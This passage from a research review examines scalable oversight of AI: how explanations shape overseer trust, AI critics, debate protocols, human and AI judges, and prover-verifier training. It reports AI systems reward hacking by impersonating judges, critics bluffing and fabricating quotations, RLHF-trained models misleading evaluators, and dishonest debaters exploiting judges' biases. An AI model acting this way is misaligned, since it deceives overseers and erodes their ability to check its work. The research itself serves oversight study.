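The lists did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts thought only about 40% of the AI's suggestions were likely to help a non-expert. An overseer who lets an AI decide what to check may end up confirming points that were never in doubt.

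People became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. So did a later group who could earn an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that when people found evidence for any part of the AI's explanation, they became more confident in its conclusion. Most of the statements in a wrong explanation may be true, so someone who checks them in turn will keep finding support until they reach the error.

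Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not isolate it. The AI may have been wrong on questions where the online evidence was misleading, in which case people who never saw its answer might have made the same mistakes. To test this, researchers would need to compare people who saw the AI's answer with people who didn't, on the questions the AI got wrong. Ten people researched every question without seeing the AI's answer and were right 73% of the time, so seeing it made no clear difference to average accuracy.

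Seeing the AI's answers may have made people's scores more alike. Of the ten people who didn't see them, two scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 who did, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but an AI's advice could help weak overseers while holding back the best ones.

Accepting every answer from the AI would have scored 75%, slightly above the average score in either experiment. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging people's reliance on an AI by its outcome and by the strategy behind it. By outcome, everyone who accepted a wrong answer relied on the AI too much. But accepting everything was hard to beat as a strategy for getting the most answers right, even though it would have caught no errors.

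### Explanations in a real screening process

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers. But organizations often use AI for decisions with no known right answer, such as which new ideas deserve funding. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

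Evaluators who had an AI's help were 19% more likely to make the choice it recommended, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. They also made better decisions than people working alone. Adding written rationales to the recommendations made people follow them more often but did not improve their decisions further. People were more likely to agree when a rationale was persuasive and when its assessments on different criteria were consistent with one another.

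Consistency is a weak sign that a rationale is right, because an AI that misunderstands an idea can misjudge it consistently on every criterion. Lane and colleagues also found signs that the rationales may have led evaluators to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. Such mistakes are hard to discover, since an organization rarely learns how a rejected idea would have turned out.

### Wrong explanations for right answers

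An AI can also give a bad explanation for a correct answer. If the overseer accepts the answer, the explanation does no harm to the current decision, but the overseer may use it to judge the next case.

In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. For 12 buildings, people received no help, the AI's answer alone, the answer with a correct explanation, or the answer with an incorrect one. An incorrect explanation might, for example, justify the answer "Art Nouveau" with features typical of Art Deco. Everyone then classified six more buildings without help.

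| Earlier help | Later accuracy without help |
|---|---|
| None | 51.3% |
| AI answer alone | 65.4% |
| Answer with a correct explanation | 72.5% |
| Answer with an incorrect explanation | 63.3% |

The researchers call the difference between correct and incorrect explanations significant, but its p-value was 0.085, above the usual threshold of 0.05. People who had seen incorrect explanations did about as well as those who had seen none. The evidence of harm was stronger when the researchers asked people to describe each style. Those who had seen incorrect explanations averaged 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046).

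The result suggests that researchers should not judge an explanation only by whether people accept the right answers. An overseer who learns a false rule from an AI may later use it to approve a wrong answer, and nobody would trace the mistake back to the earlier case.

### What helps readers tell right from wrong

The best-supported way to help readers tell right verdicts from wrong ones is to give them something they can easily check. This worked in the mazes, and in Si and colleagues' study, the Wikipedia passages produced the largest gap between how often people agreed with right and wrong verdicts. Adding the AI's explanation to the passages made people agree more often with both, without helping them tell the two apart. Zhou and colleagues' interactive displays, which put the original numbers next to the reasoning, probably also helped by making the reasoning easier to check.

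Arguments against an answer seem to make people accept fewer wrong answers, but they can also make people reject correct ones. Bansal and colleagues tried to avoid this by showing the case for the second-most-likely answer only when the AI was less confident than usual. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The AI was wrong on 7 of the 25 reviews in the less confident half of each set, or 28%. In Si and colleagues' study, two-sided arguments would start to raise accuracy at an error rate of 40%, although the tasks were too different for an exact comparison.

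A polished argument for the AI's own answer mainly raises people's trust in it. The argument may contain useful information, but people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. A coherent narrative has a similar effect, and so does a confident final sentence, which raised acceptance in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

Changing when people see the AI's answer may also help. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments recorded their own view first, a mild form of cognitive forcing, and many still moved towards the AI's wrong answers. A stronger measure would be to show the arguments for each option without revealing which one the AI prefers, so that readers have to weigh the arguments before they can defer to the AI. Debates between AIs can work this way, but an overseer who can guess which answer the AI would choose may still be biased.

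## Adding a critic or an opponent

Someone reading a long argument alone has to check every step for errors. A second AI can shorten the search by pointing to steps that may be wrong. It can be a critic, which comments on another system's answer, or an opponent, which argues for a different answer.

### Critics

In 2022, OpenAI trained a language model to describe flaws in summaries. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) reports that people who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them, in about the same time. They found more flaws at every level of severity, with the largest increase in minor ones. Making the model larger improved its critiques more than its summaries, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

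Finding more flaws does not necessarily lead to better verdicts. People who saw critiques also rated the summaries lower, which is an improvement if the summaries were bad but not if the critiques made people too harsh on good ones. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they took from the model, perhaps because the rest needed no editing or because people copied them without much thought.

Critics also report flaws that don't exist. In 2024, OpenAI tested AI critics on code that people had inserted bugs into. Both ChatGPT and a model trained for the task caught substantially more of the bugs than experienced contractors did, but they also reported bugs that weren't there. Contractors who worked with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the AI did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

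Using a critic as a filter becomes less practical as real errors become rarer, because a larger share of its warnings are false alarms. A critic rewarded for finding faults may flag almost every solution, so researchers need to test critics on correct solutions too.

Researchers testing a critic need to know where the errors are. The FindTheFlaws datasets contain long solutions to questions in fields such as medicine, mathematics and programming, with experts' notes on whether each solution is right and where the faulty ones go wrong. Researchers can use the notes to check whether a critic has found the real error or has objected to something harmless in a wrong solution.

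### How a debate narrows a disagreement

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, because the honest AI could concentrate on a single weak point.

Suppose an AI, the proponent, reports how much a hospital group spent last year. The group has ten regions, each region has ten clinics, and each clinic has ten invoices, so there are 1,000 invoices in all. Another AI, the opponent, says the total is wrong.

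1. The proponent lists the ten regional totals, and the judge confirms that they add up to the overall total.
2. The opponent disputes one region. The proponent lists the totals for its ten clinics, and the judge adds them up.
3. The opponent disputes one clinic. The proponent lists its ten invoices, and the judge adds them up.
4. The opponent disputes one invoice, and the judge compares the figure with the original document.

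The judge reads 30 figures and one invoice instead of 1,000 invoices. If the overall total is wrong but the regional totals add up to it, at least one regional total is also wrong. The same is true of the clinics and the invoices, so an opponent that knows where the error is can always lead the judge to it. If every figure is right, a dishonest opponent has no wrong invoice to show. In this example, the debate is both complete and sound. Each extra level multiplies the number of invoices by ten but adds only ten figures, so the judge would read 60 figures in a debate over a million invoices.

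These advantages disappear if the opponent doesn't know where the error is. If one invoice is wrong and the opponent chooses at random each time, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding that invoice.

The judge must also be reliable on any point a debater might raise. Suppose the judge misreads amounts in foreign currencies, and only one of the 1,000 invoices is in a foreign currency. Someone checking a random sample would probably never see that invoice, but a dishonest opponent could direct the judge to it and get a correct total rejected.

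### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest amount of a debate that a judge has to read. In its method, called cross-examination, the proponent writes out every step of a calculation in advance. The opponent then names one step that does not follow from the steps it depends on, and the judge checks only that step.

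For a calculation made up of *s* elementary logical steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. The log₂(*s*) bits identify the step in dispute, and the other three give that step's claimed result and its two inputs. The judge therefore reads at most 23 bits for a calculation with a million steps and 43 for one with a trillion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits needed grows very slowly with the size of the input, for every problem that a debate of manageable length can settle. They also say that about 20 bits are enough for a problem with a million bits of input, however complex the problem is, but their theorems don't quite support this. About 20 is the minimum when every bit of the input matters, and harder problems can need several times as many.

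The result concerns elementary steps, which anyone can check from a table of rules. A step in an argument about whether a drug is safe may take an hour and some knowledge of medicine to check, so even a small number of steps could mean a lot of work. The proofs also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who always know where an error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list experiments with real language models as future work.

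### Errors that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious difficulty for debate, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can produce an argument with so many parts that neither side can find the error, even if the honest debater knows the conclusion is false.

For example, a computer can quickly establish that a 600-digit number is not prime, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. A dishonest AI could claim that such a number is prime by splitting the possible factors into ten ranges and asserting that none of them contains a factor. The honest opponent knows that at least one range does, but not which one. It guesses, the dishonest AI divides that range into ten smaller ones, and the opponent has to guess again. After hundreds of rounds, they reach a single number, which almost certainly isn't a factor. The judge tries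 the division, gets a remainder and decides in favor of the dishonest AI.

In this example, the opponent could answer the false argument by showing the judge the quick test for primes. Other false arguments may have no such short reply. The judge can't just believe an opponent who says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, proposed a way to avoid the problem. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true, without having to say which one is false. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that sub-claim.

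In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator might assign each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. Together, these estimates imply that one range probably contains a factor. To win, the prover would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong, which it can't do because it can't locate the factor either.

The guarantee that an honest estimator can win without far more computing power than the prover depends on stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims do not change the conclusion. The argument about the ranges is unstable, because a single factor hidden in an enormous range refutes it. An honest AI with a true conclusion would therefore need to find a stable argument for it, and some true conclusions may not have one.

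### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one, and the estimator's best strategy can depend in complicated ways on what the prover does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol without these limits for the same kinds of problem. The proponent loses if the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, following a fixed rule, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

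They give the example of a research claim that the judge will accept if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proponent says that 66 of them qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the proponent has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who doesn't know which ones are misdescribed can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a 1 in 4 chance of catching a false statement.

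If the proponent says that only 50 of the 99 papers qualify, one false statement would overturn the conclusion, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets the opponent object that this argument is too sensitive. Li, Xun and colleagues think that people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on many uncertain judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong.

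When an argument has several levels, the chances at each level multiply. With three levels like the one with 66 papers, a random path leads to a false statement at least 1 time in 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times would give a 95% chance of finding one. This is far fewer debates than the number of statements in the full argument, which would be nearly a million.

This saving doesn't apply to mathematical proofs, because every step has to be right. If a proof has ten parts at each of three levels and one elementary step is false, a random path finds it 1 time in 1,000, which is no better than picking one of the proof's elementary steps at random. Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better for a given argument without making assumptions about how human judgments work. A debate about a proof therefore depends on an opponent that can find the error.

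### Early experiments with people

The first experiments with human judges had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading comprehension questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The experts could read a passage that the judges could not see. The judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

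In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also had AI debaters argue about stories that the judges could not read. Debate helped the judges, and people were better judges than AI models in every version of the experiment.

When only the debaters can read the source text, an opponent may help mainly by quoting facts the judge needs. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on questions where the debaters had no private text, and debate often did no better than letting the judge answer directly. An overseer checking an AI's proof is usually in a similar position to these judges, able to read the whole argument but less able than the AI to follow it.

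### Debate and consultancy in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of human judges. It analyzes the judgments of 507 non-experts on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and images of black holes.

Each person chose between two statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the country had only paid for research and then dropped the idea as unworkable. People rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

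Some people then discussed the debate in a small group or with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. The researchers also simulated votes afterwards by forming 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. In a weighted version of the vote, more confident people had more influence.

| Procedure | Right at first | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
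|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

The improvements were statistically significant only for debate alone and the two kinds of vote. Consultancy did not make people more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did.

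The gain from debate looks larger because people started below 50%, the score they would get by guessing. The researchers had written plausible falsehoods and balanced the sample so that about half the people began with a false belief. After the debate, 53 of 92 people were right. A group that guessed would do at least that well about 9% of the time, so the final score alone is weak evidence that debate leads people to the truth.

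How people changed their minds is better evidence. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer. Of the 38 who were right, only 4 (11%) switched to the wrong one. With consultancy, people switched about equally often whether they had been wrong (16 of 39) or right (18 of 41). So the debates seem to have given people some information about which statement was true.

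Among people who began with a false belief about the subject, debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing. Among people who began with a true belief, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%.

Group discussion added almost nothing to the debate. Voting takes less time than discussion because nobody has to meet, but it still uses three people's time for each decision. Answers that people gave with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all answers. An organization could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist, although about one in four of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

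### What the debates tested

Carro and colleagues chose questions that are hard because they concern unfamiliar facts, not because they take many steps of reasoning. In the debate on supersonic flight, one AI says Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other says nobody had developed an aircraft that could reliably fly at supersonic speeds. People weren't allowed to look anything up, so they had to decide which AI to believe. An overseer could normally check such a fact in seconds.

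The 100-word limit kept people's attention but left no room to follow a disagreement down to its smallest part, as in the invoice example. A debater could state a fact and attack the other side's facts, but could not lead the judge through a long calculation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about recursive debate or errors in proofs. In addition, no domain experts checked the statements.

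Most of the AI judges, which were generally weaker than the debaters, did not improve as much with debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did. When the researchers instructed models to start from assigned beliefs, half of them false, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 7 and 10 percentage points, but others barely changed.

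These results make it risky to test a debate format on AI judges and assume that people will respond in the same way.

### Judges who respond to style

A debate is only sound if the judge can resist a dishonest debater who argues well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with detective stories. One AI accused the guilty suspect and the other accused an innocent one. Each of the 369 judges read one debate but not the story, and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

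In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a known bias. The rewritten speeches were longer, used more jargon, contained logical fallacies or were designed to anchor the judge to information from earlier in the debate. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. The study was too small to show which of the four changes mattered.

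An ordinary attempt at manipulation may have a smaller effect, because the researchers used only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. But nobody had trained the debaters to win, and a trained debater might find better tricks.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the AI accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but they used only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each story. The culprit may have been easier to identify in the two stories where the accusing AI spoke first. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write their speeches for each round at the same time and by using both orders.

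Judges who later explained their verdicts by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This may just be because better judges pay more attention to evidence, but it would be easy to test whether telling every judge to look for physical evidence improves their verdicts.

The AIs could also cooperate instead of competing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AIs with different answers looked for the crux, the premise or inference that caused their disagreement, and either could change its answer. On expert-level questions, AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate.

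Giving the judge one disputed premise to check is a sensible way to save attention. But when the two AIs agree, the judge will usually accept their answer even if it is wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume the AIs are broadly honest, so their method does not protect an overseer against models that try to deceive.

### Training models through debate

The debaters described so far are already trained models following instructions. Developers can also use debates during training, so that a model learns to write answers that withstand criticism. This is an alternative to training a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify.

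*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to play two roles. The generator solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the critic argued that the generator's solution was wrong. A weaker model judged eight times whether each solution's final answer was correct. If six of the eight verdicts favored the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress.

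They compared this with training the generator alone to satisfy the same judge. The generator trained alone soon learned to get the judge's approval without giving correct solutions, which is called reward hacking. Its solutions included authoritative remarks and text written as if by the judge or a critic. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

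With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the generator's accuracy did not collapse. The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the right answers. The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the weaker judge. Preventing the collapse matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

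The critic learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also learned to quibble about the wording of problems. In one version, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it more when the judge rejected them. By the end of training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. An overseer reading its critiques would have to expect false alarms.

When the researchers made the judge weaker still, the critic bluffed, made up quotations from the generator's solution and wrote in capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Letting the generator reply helped the judge stay reliable and made the generator more accurate, but the generator used many of the same tricks in its replies.

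Another training experiment in 2026, by L. Wells and colleagues, had a less encouraging result. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results differed partly because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve before training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without training and found that it helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

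Kenton and colleagues also tried to improve the judge's verdicts by telling a generator with no critic to write its solutions in short, numbered steps. The generator's accuracy peaked at a lower level than before and then fell rapidly. A layout that helps people find errors in a finished solution may therefore do little to stop a model from learning to exploit its judge.

The length of the critiques mattered more. When the critic had no length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but a critic may be unable to explain a subtle error in so few words.

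A critic that can recognize an error may still fail to convince a judge of it. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway for the critic to learn what would persuade it.

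## Training a model to write solutions that weaker checkers can verify

Developers can change how a model writes by changing what they reward during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that got a high reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training does nothing to keep the rest of the solution readable. If it depends on people's approval, a solution with a mistake that nobody notices gets the same reward as a correct one. Developers can also reward solutions that a weaker model can check, and hope that people will find them easier to check too.

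### Rewarding only correct answers

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school arithmetic, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. Contractors with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on questions that the model could not reliably answer. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

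Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as a statistical distance between what a model writes and what people would write for the same problem. They prove that drift has no upper limit when the reward depends only on the answer, but is limited when a model learns by imitating written examples. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and take this to suggest that developers can't make a model's reasoning easier to monitor without harming its performance.

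The proof doesn't support that last conclusion. The distance measures differences in answers as well as in reasoning, so a model drifts by being right more often than people are. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time. As a model's success rate on it approaches 100%, its drift grows without limit, even if it explains every answer in plain English. Sullivan and Koller accept that drift can come entirely from the answers, but they reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model with human-like reasoning would have to attach right answers to wrong reasoning. The model could instead write correct reasoning in ordinary language.

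Sullivan and Koller tested three small models on the GSM8K arithmetic problems. Other small models read part of each solution, without the problem, and guessed which answer it would reach. Two of the tested models initially solved fewer than 10% of the problems. The readers guessed less accurately when these two had been trained with reinforcement learning than when they had been trained on written solutions. For the third model, which could already solve about 61% of the problems, there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when a model has to discover new methods. Three models are too few to establish this, and no people read the solutions.

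There is some practical evidence of a trade-off between readability and performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning traces. Sullivan and Koller report that penalizing this made the traces more readable but reduced performance. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose, who found unintelligible passages in the traces of leading models. Performance fell considerably when Jose removed these passages, so the models seem to have been using them.

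### Rewarding human approval

Most chatbots learn partly from human ratings. Developers collect ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects the people who check a model's outputs. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

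For questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot ratings. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Wrong verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
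| Questions, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs more often and accepted many more wrong ones. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on the later outputs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

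After training, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on tests. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

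Wen and colleagues present this as the result of standard training practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, where they report what they consider major bugs in the code. During training, the question-answering model received only the beginning of each passage, which in nearly nine cases out of ten did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The question-answering model could therefore rarely find the right answer, and its best available strategy was to guess persuasively, because the reward model could not recognize a correct answer.

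When Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems, switched to a newer model and repeated the training with general ratings, accuracy rose to over 70%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two experiments. The original researchers replied that they had left the passage out deliberately, since real raters often lack the time to check a long source.

The evaluators' verdicts remain good evidence that a model can learn to mislead people who have the source in front of them, but weak evidence that ordinary approval training has this effect. A reasonable lesson is that approval is most dangerous as a reward when raters can't see the information that would settle the question, as is often the case for overseers.

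*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on approval, more than 80% of its responses earned the top rating, a 48% increase. On a test about marketplace advice, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and true but misleading statements. The experiment counted misleading language but did not test whether people caught errors.

### The prover-verifier game

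In theoretical computer science, an interactive proof is one in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. In 2021, Cem Anil and colleagues turned this idea into a game for training AI. Kirchner and colleagues adapted it to language models that solve arithmetic problems.

Let x be a problem and z a solution. Correct(x, z) is 1 if the solution's final answer matches the known answer, and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier gives the solution a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. In this notation, the two parts of checkability are:

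- **Completeness:** for every problem x, the prover's solution z has correct(x, z) = 1 and v(x, z) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem x and every prover of the same kind, if that prover's solution z has correct(x, z) = 0, then v(x, z) = 0.

A solution that reaches the right answer through a mistake therefore counts as correct.

One large model plays two provers, depending on its instructions. Both should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the helpful prover's should be correct and the sneaky prover's incorrect. The sneaky prover is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

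Each round has two phases. In the first, a small model learns to be the verifier from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. It gives each solution a score V, which can be any number. The loss for a pair is −ln σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d), so the loss is small when the correct solution scores much higher. A small penalty also keeps scores close to zero.

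In the second phase, the verifier stays fixed and the prover learns. It writes a batch of solutions to a problem in one role, and the researchers subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score to get V′. The reward is then:

- −1 if V′ is zero or negative.
- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky).
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role.

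### One round with invented scores

In the problem about a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long, the correct area is 50 square feet. The verifier scores a correct solution that gets 50 and an incorrect one that ignores the size of the tiles and gets 200. If the scores are 1 and 2 at first, the correct score minus the incorrect one is −1, so the loss is −ln σ(−1), or about 1.31. If training changes the scores to 3 and −1, the loss falls to about 0.02.

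The prover now writes four solutions. The table shows the rewards these same four solutions would receive in each role, although in practice the prover writes a separate batch for each.

| Solution | Score | V′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Incorrect: converts 60 inches to 6 feet and gets 60 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct but muddled | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
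| Incorrect: ignores the tile size and gets 200 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets no reward for a correct solution if the verifier can't follow it, so it learns to write solutions like the one in the first row. The sneaky prover learns to write solutions like the one that gets 60.

In the next round, the researchers add solutions like that one to the verifier's training data and retrain the verifier from its original state. It learns to give these solutions low scores, so the sneaky prover has to find a different trick.

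### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness correspond to an equilibrium of this game. The verifier commits to a way of scoring, knowing that the prover will respond in whatever way earns it the most. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The prover can be any rule that assigns a solution to each problem, so it can always find the best deception.
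- Every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution.
- The verifier's loss is smallest only when its score exactly matches correctness.
- A solution that suits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't.

Real models cannot follow every possible rule, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The reward in the example also violates the last assumption, because in the helpful role a muddled correct solution gets −1, while an incorrect one that scores slightly above average might get only −0.1.

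The researchers tried another reward that fits the theorem better, but it worked less well in practice. The helpful and sneaky provers wrote in such different styles that a very small model could tell their solutions apart throughout training. A verifier can then succeed by recognizing the style, without learning to find errors. With the first reward, the styles became almost indistinguishable by the last round.

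*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold against every prover from ones that limit the average error over a set of tasks. Classical interactive proofs provide the first kind, but their verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, which people and language models can't do.

### Results on school arithmetic

The game worked only when the verifier was smaller than the prover, but not too small. The researchers measured size by the computing power used in initial training.

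| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, inaccurate provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improved, and fooling the verifier took longer in later rounds |
| Equal | An accurate prover with poor legibility, and a verifier that did not become harder to fool |

A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all. A verifier as large as the prover may make mistakes that the prover can easily predict. Kirchner and colleagues caution that both verifier sizes might have worked with different training settings.

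The researchers also trained new sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. When the verifier was 1/100 the size of the prover, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. This is encouraging, but the researchers say their attacks were far from a complete test.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. Early solutions rambled or contained several obvious mistakes. A later one answers a problem about two people who need to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. It adds up the areas correctly, then gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow correctly from the wrong number, including rounding up to four gallons when three are enough.

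### Human judges with 45 seconds

In the main human study, 75 contractors judged solutions from different stages of training and gave 15,983 verdicts. They had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions in random order, worked for at most four hours and never learned which verdicts were right. The researchers excluded four people whose results were no better than chance.

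People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. By the end, they judged these solutions about as accurately as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The game therefore made the model more accurate and kept its solutions as legible as the original model's, but not more legible.

The incorrect solutions in this study were the helpful prover's own mistakes. People saw the sneaky prover's solutions only in an earlier pilot study. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Learning would tend to hide a fall in accuracy, but fatigue could produce one.

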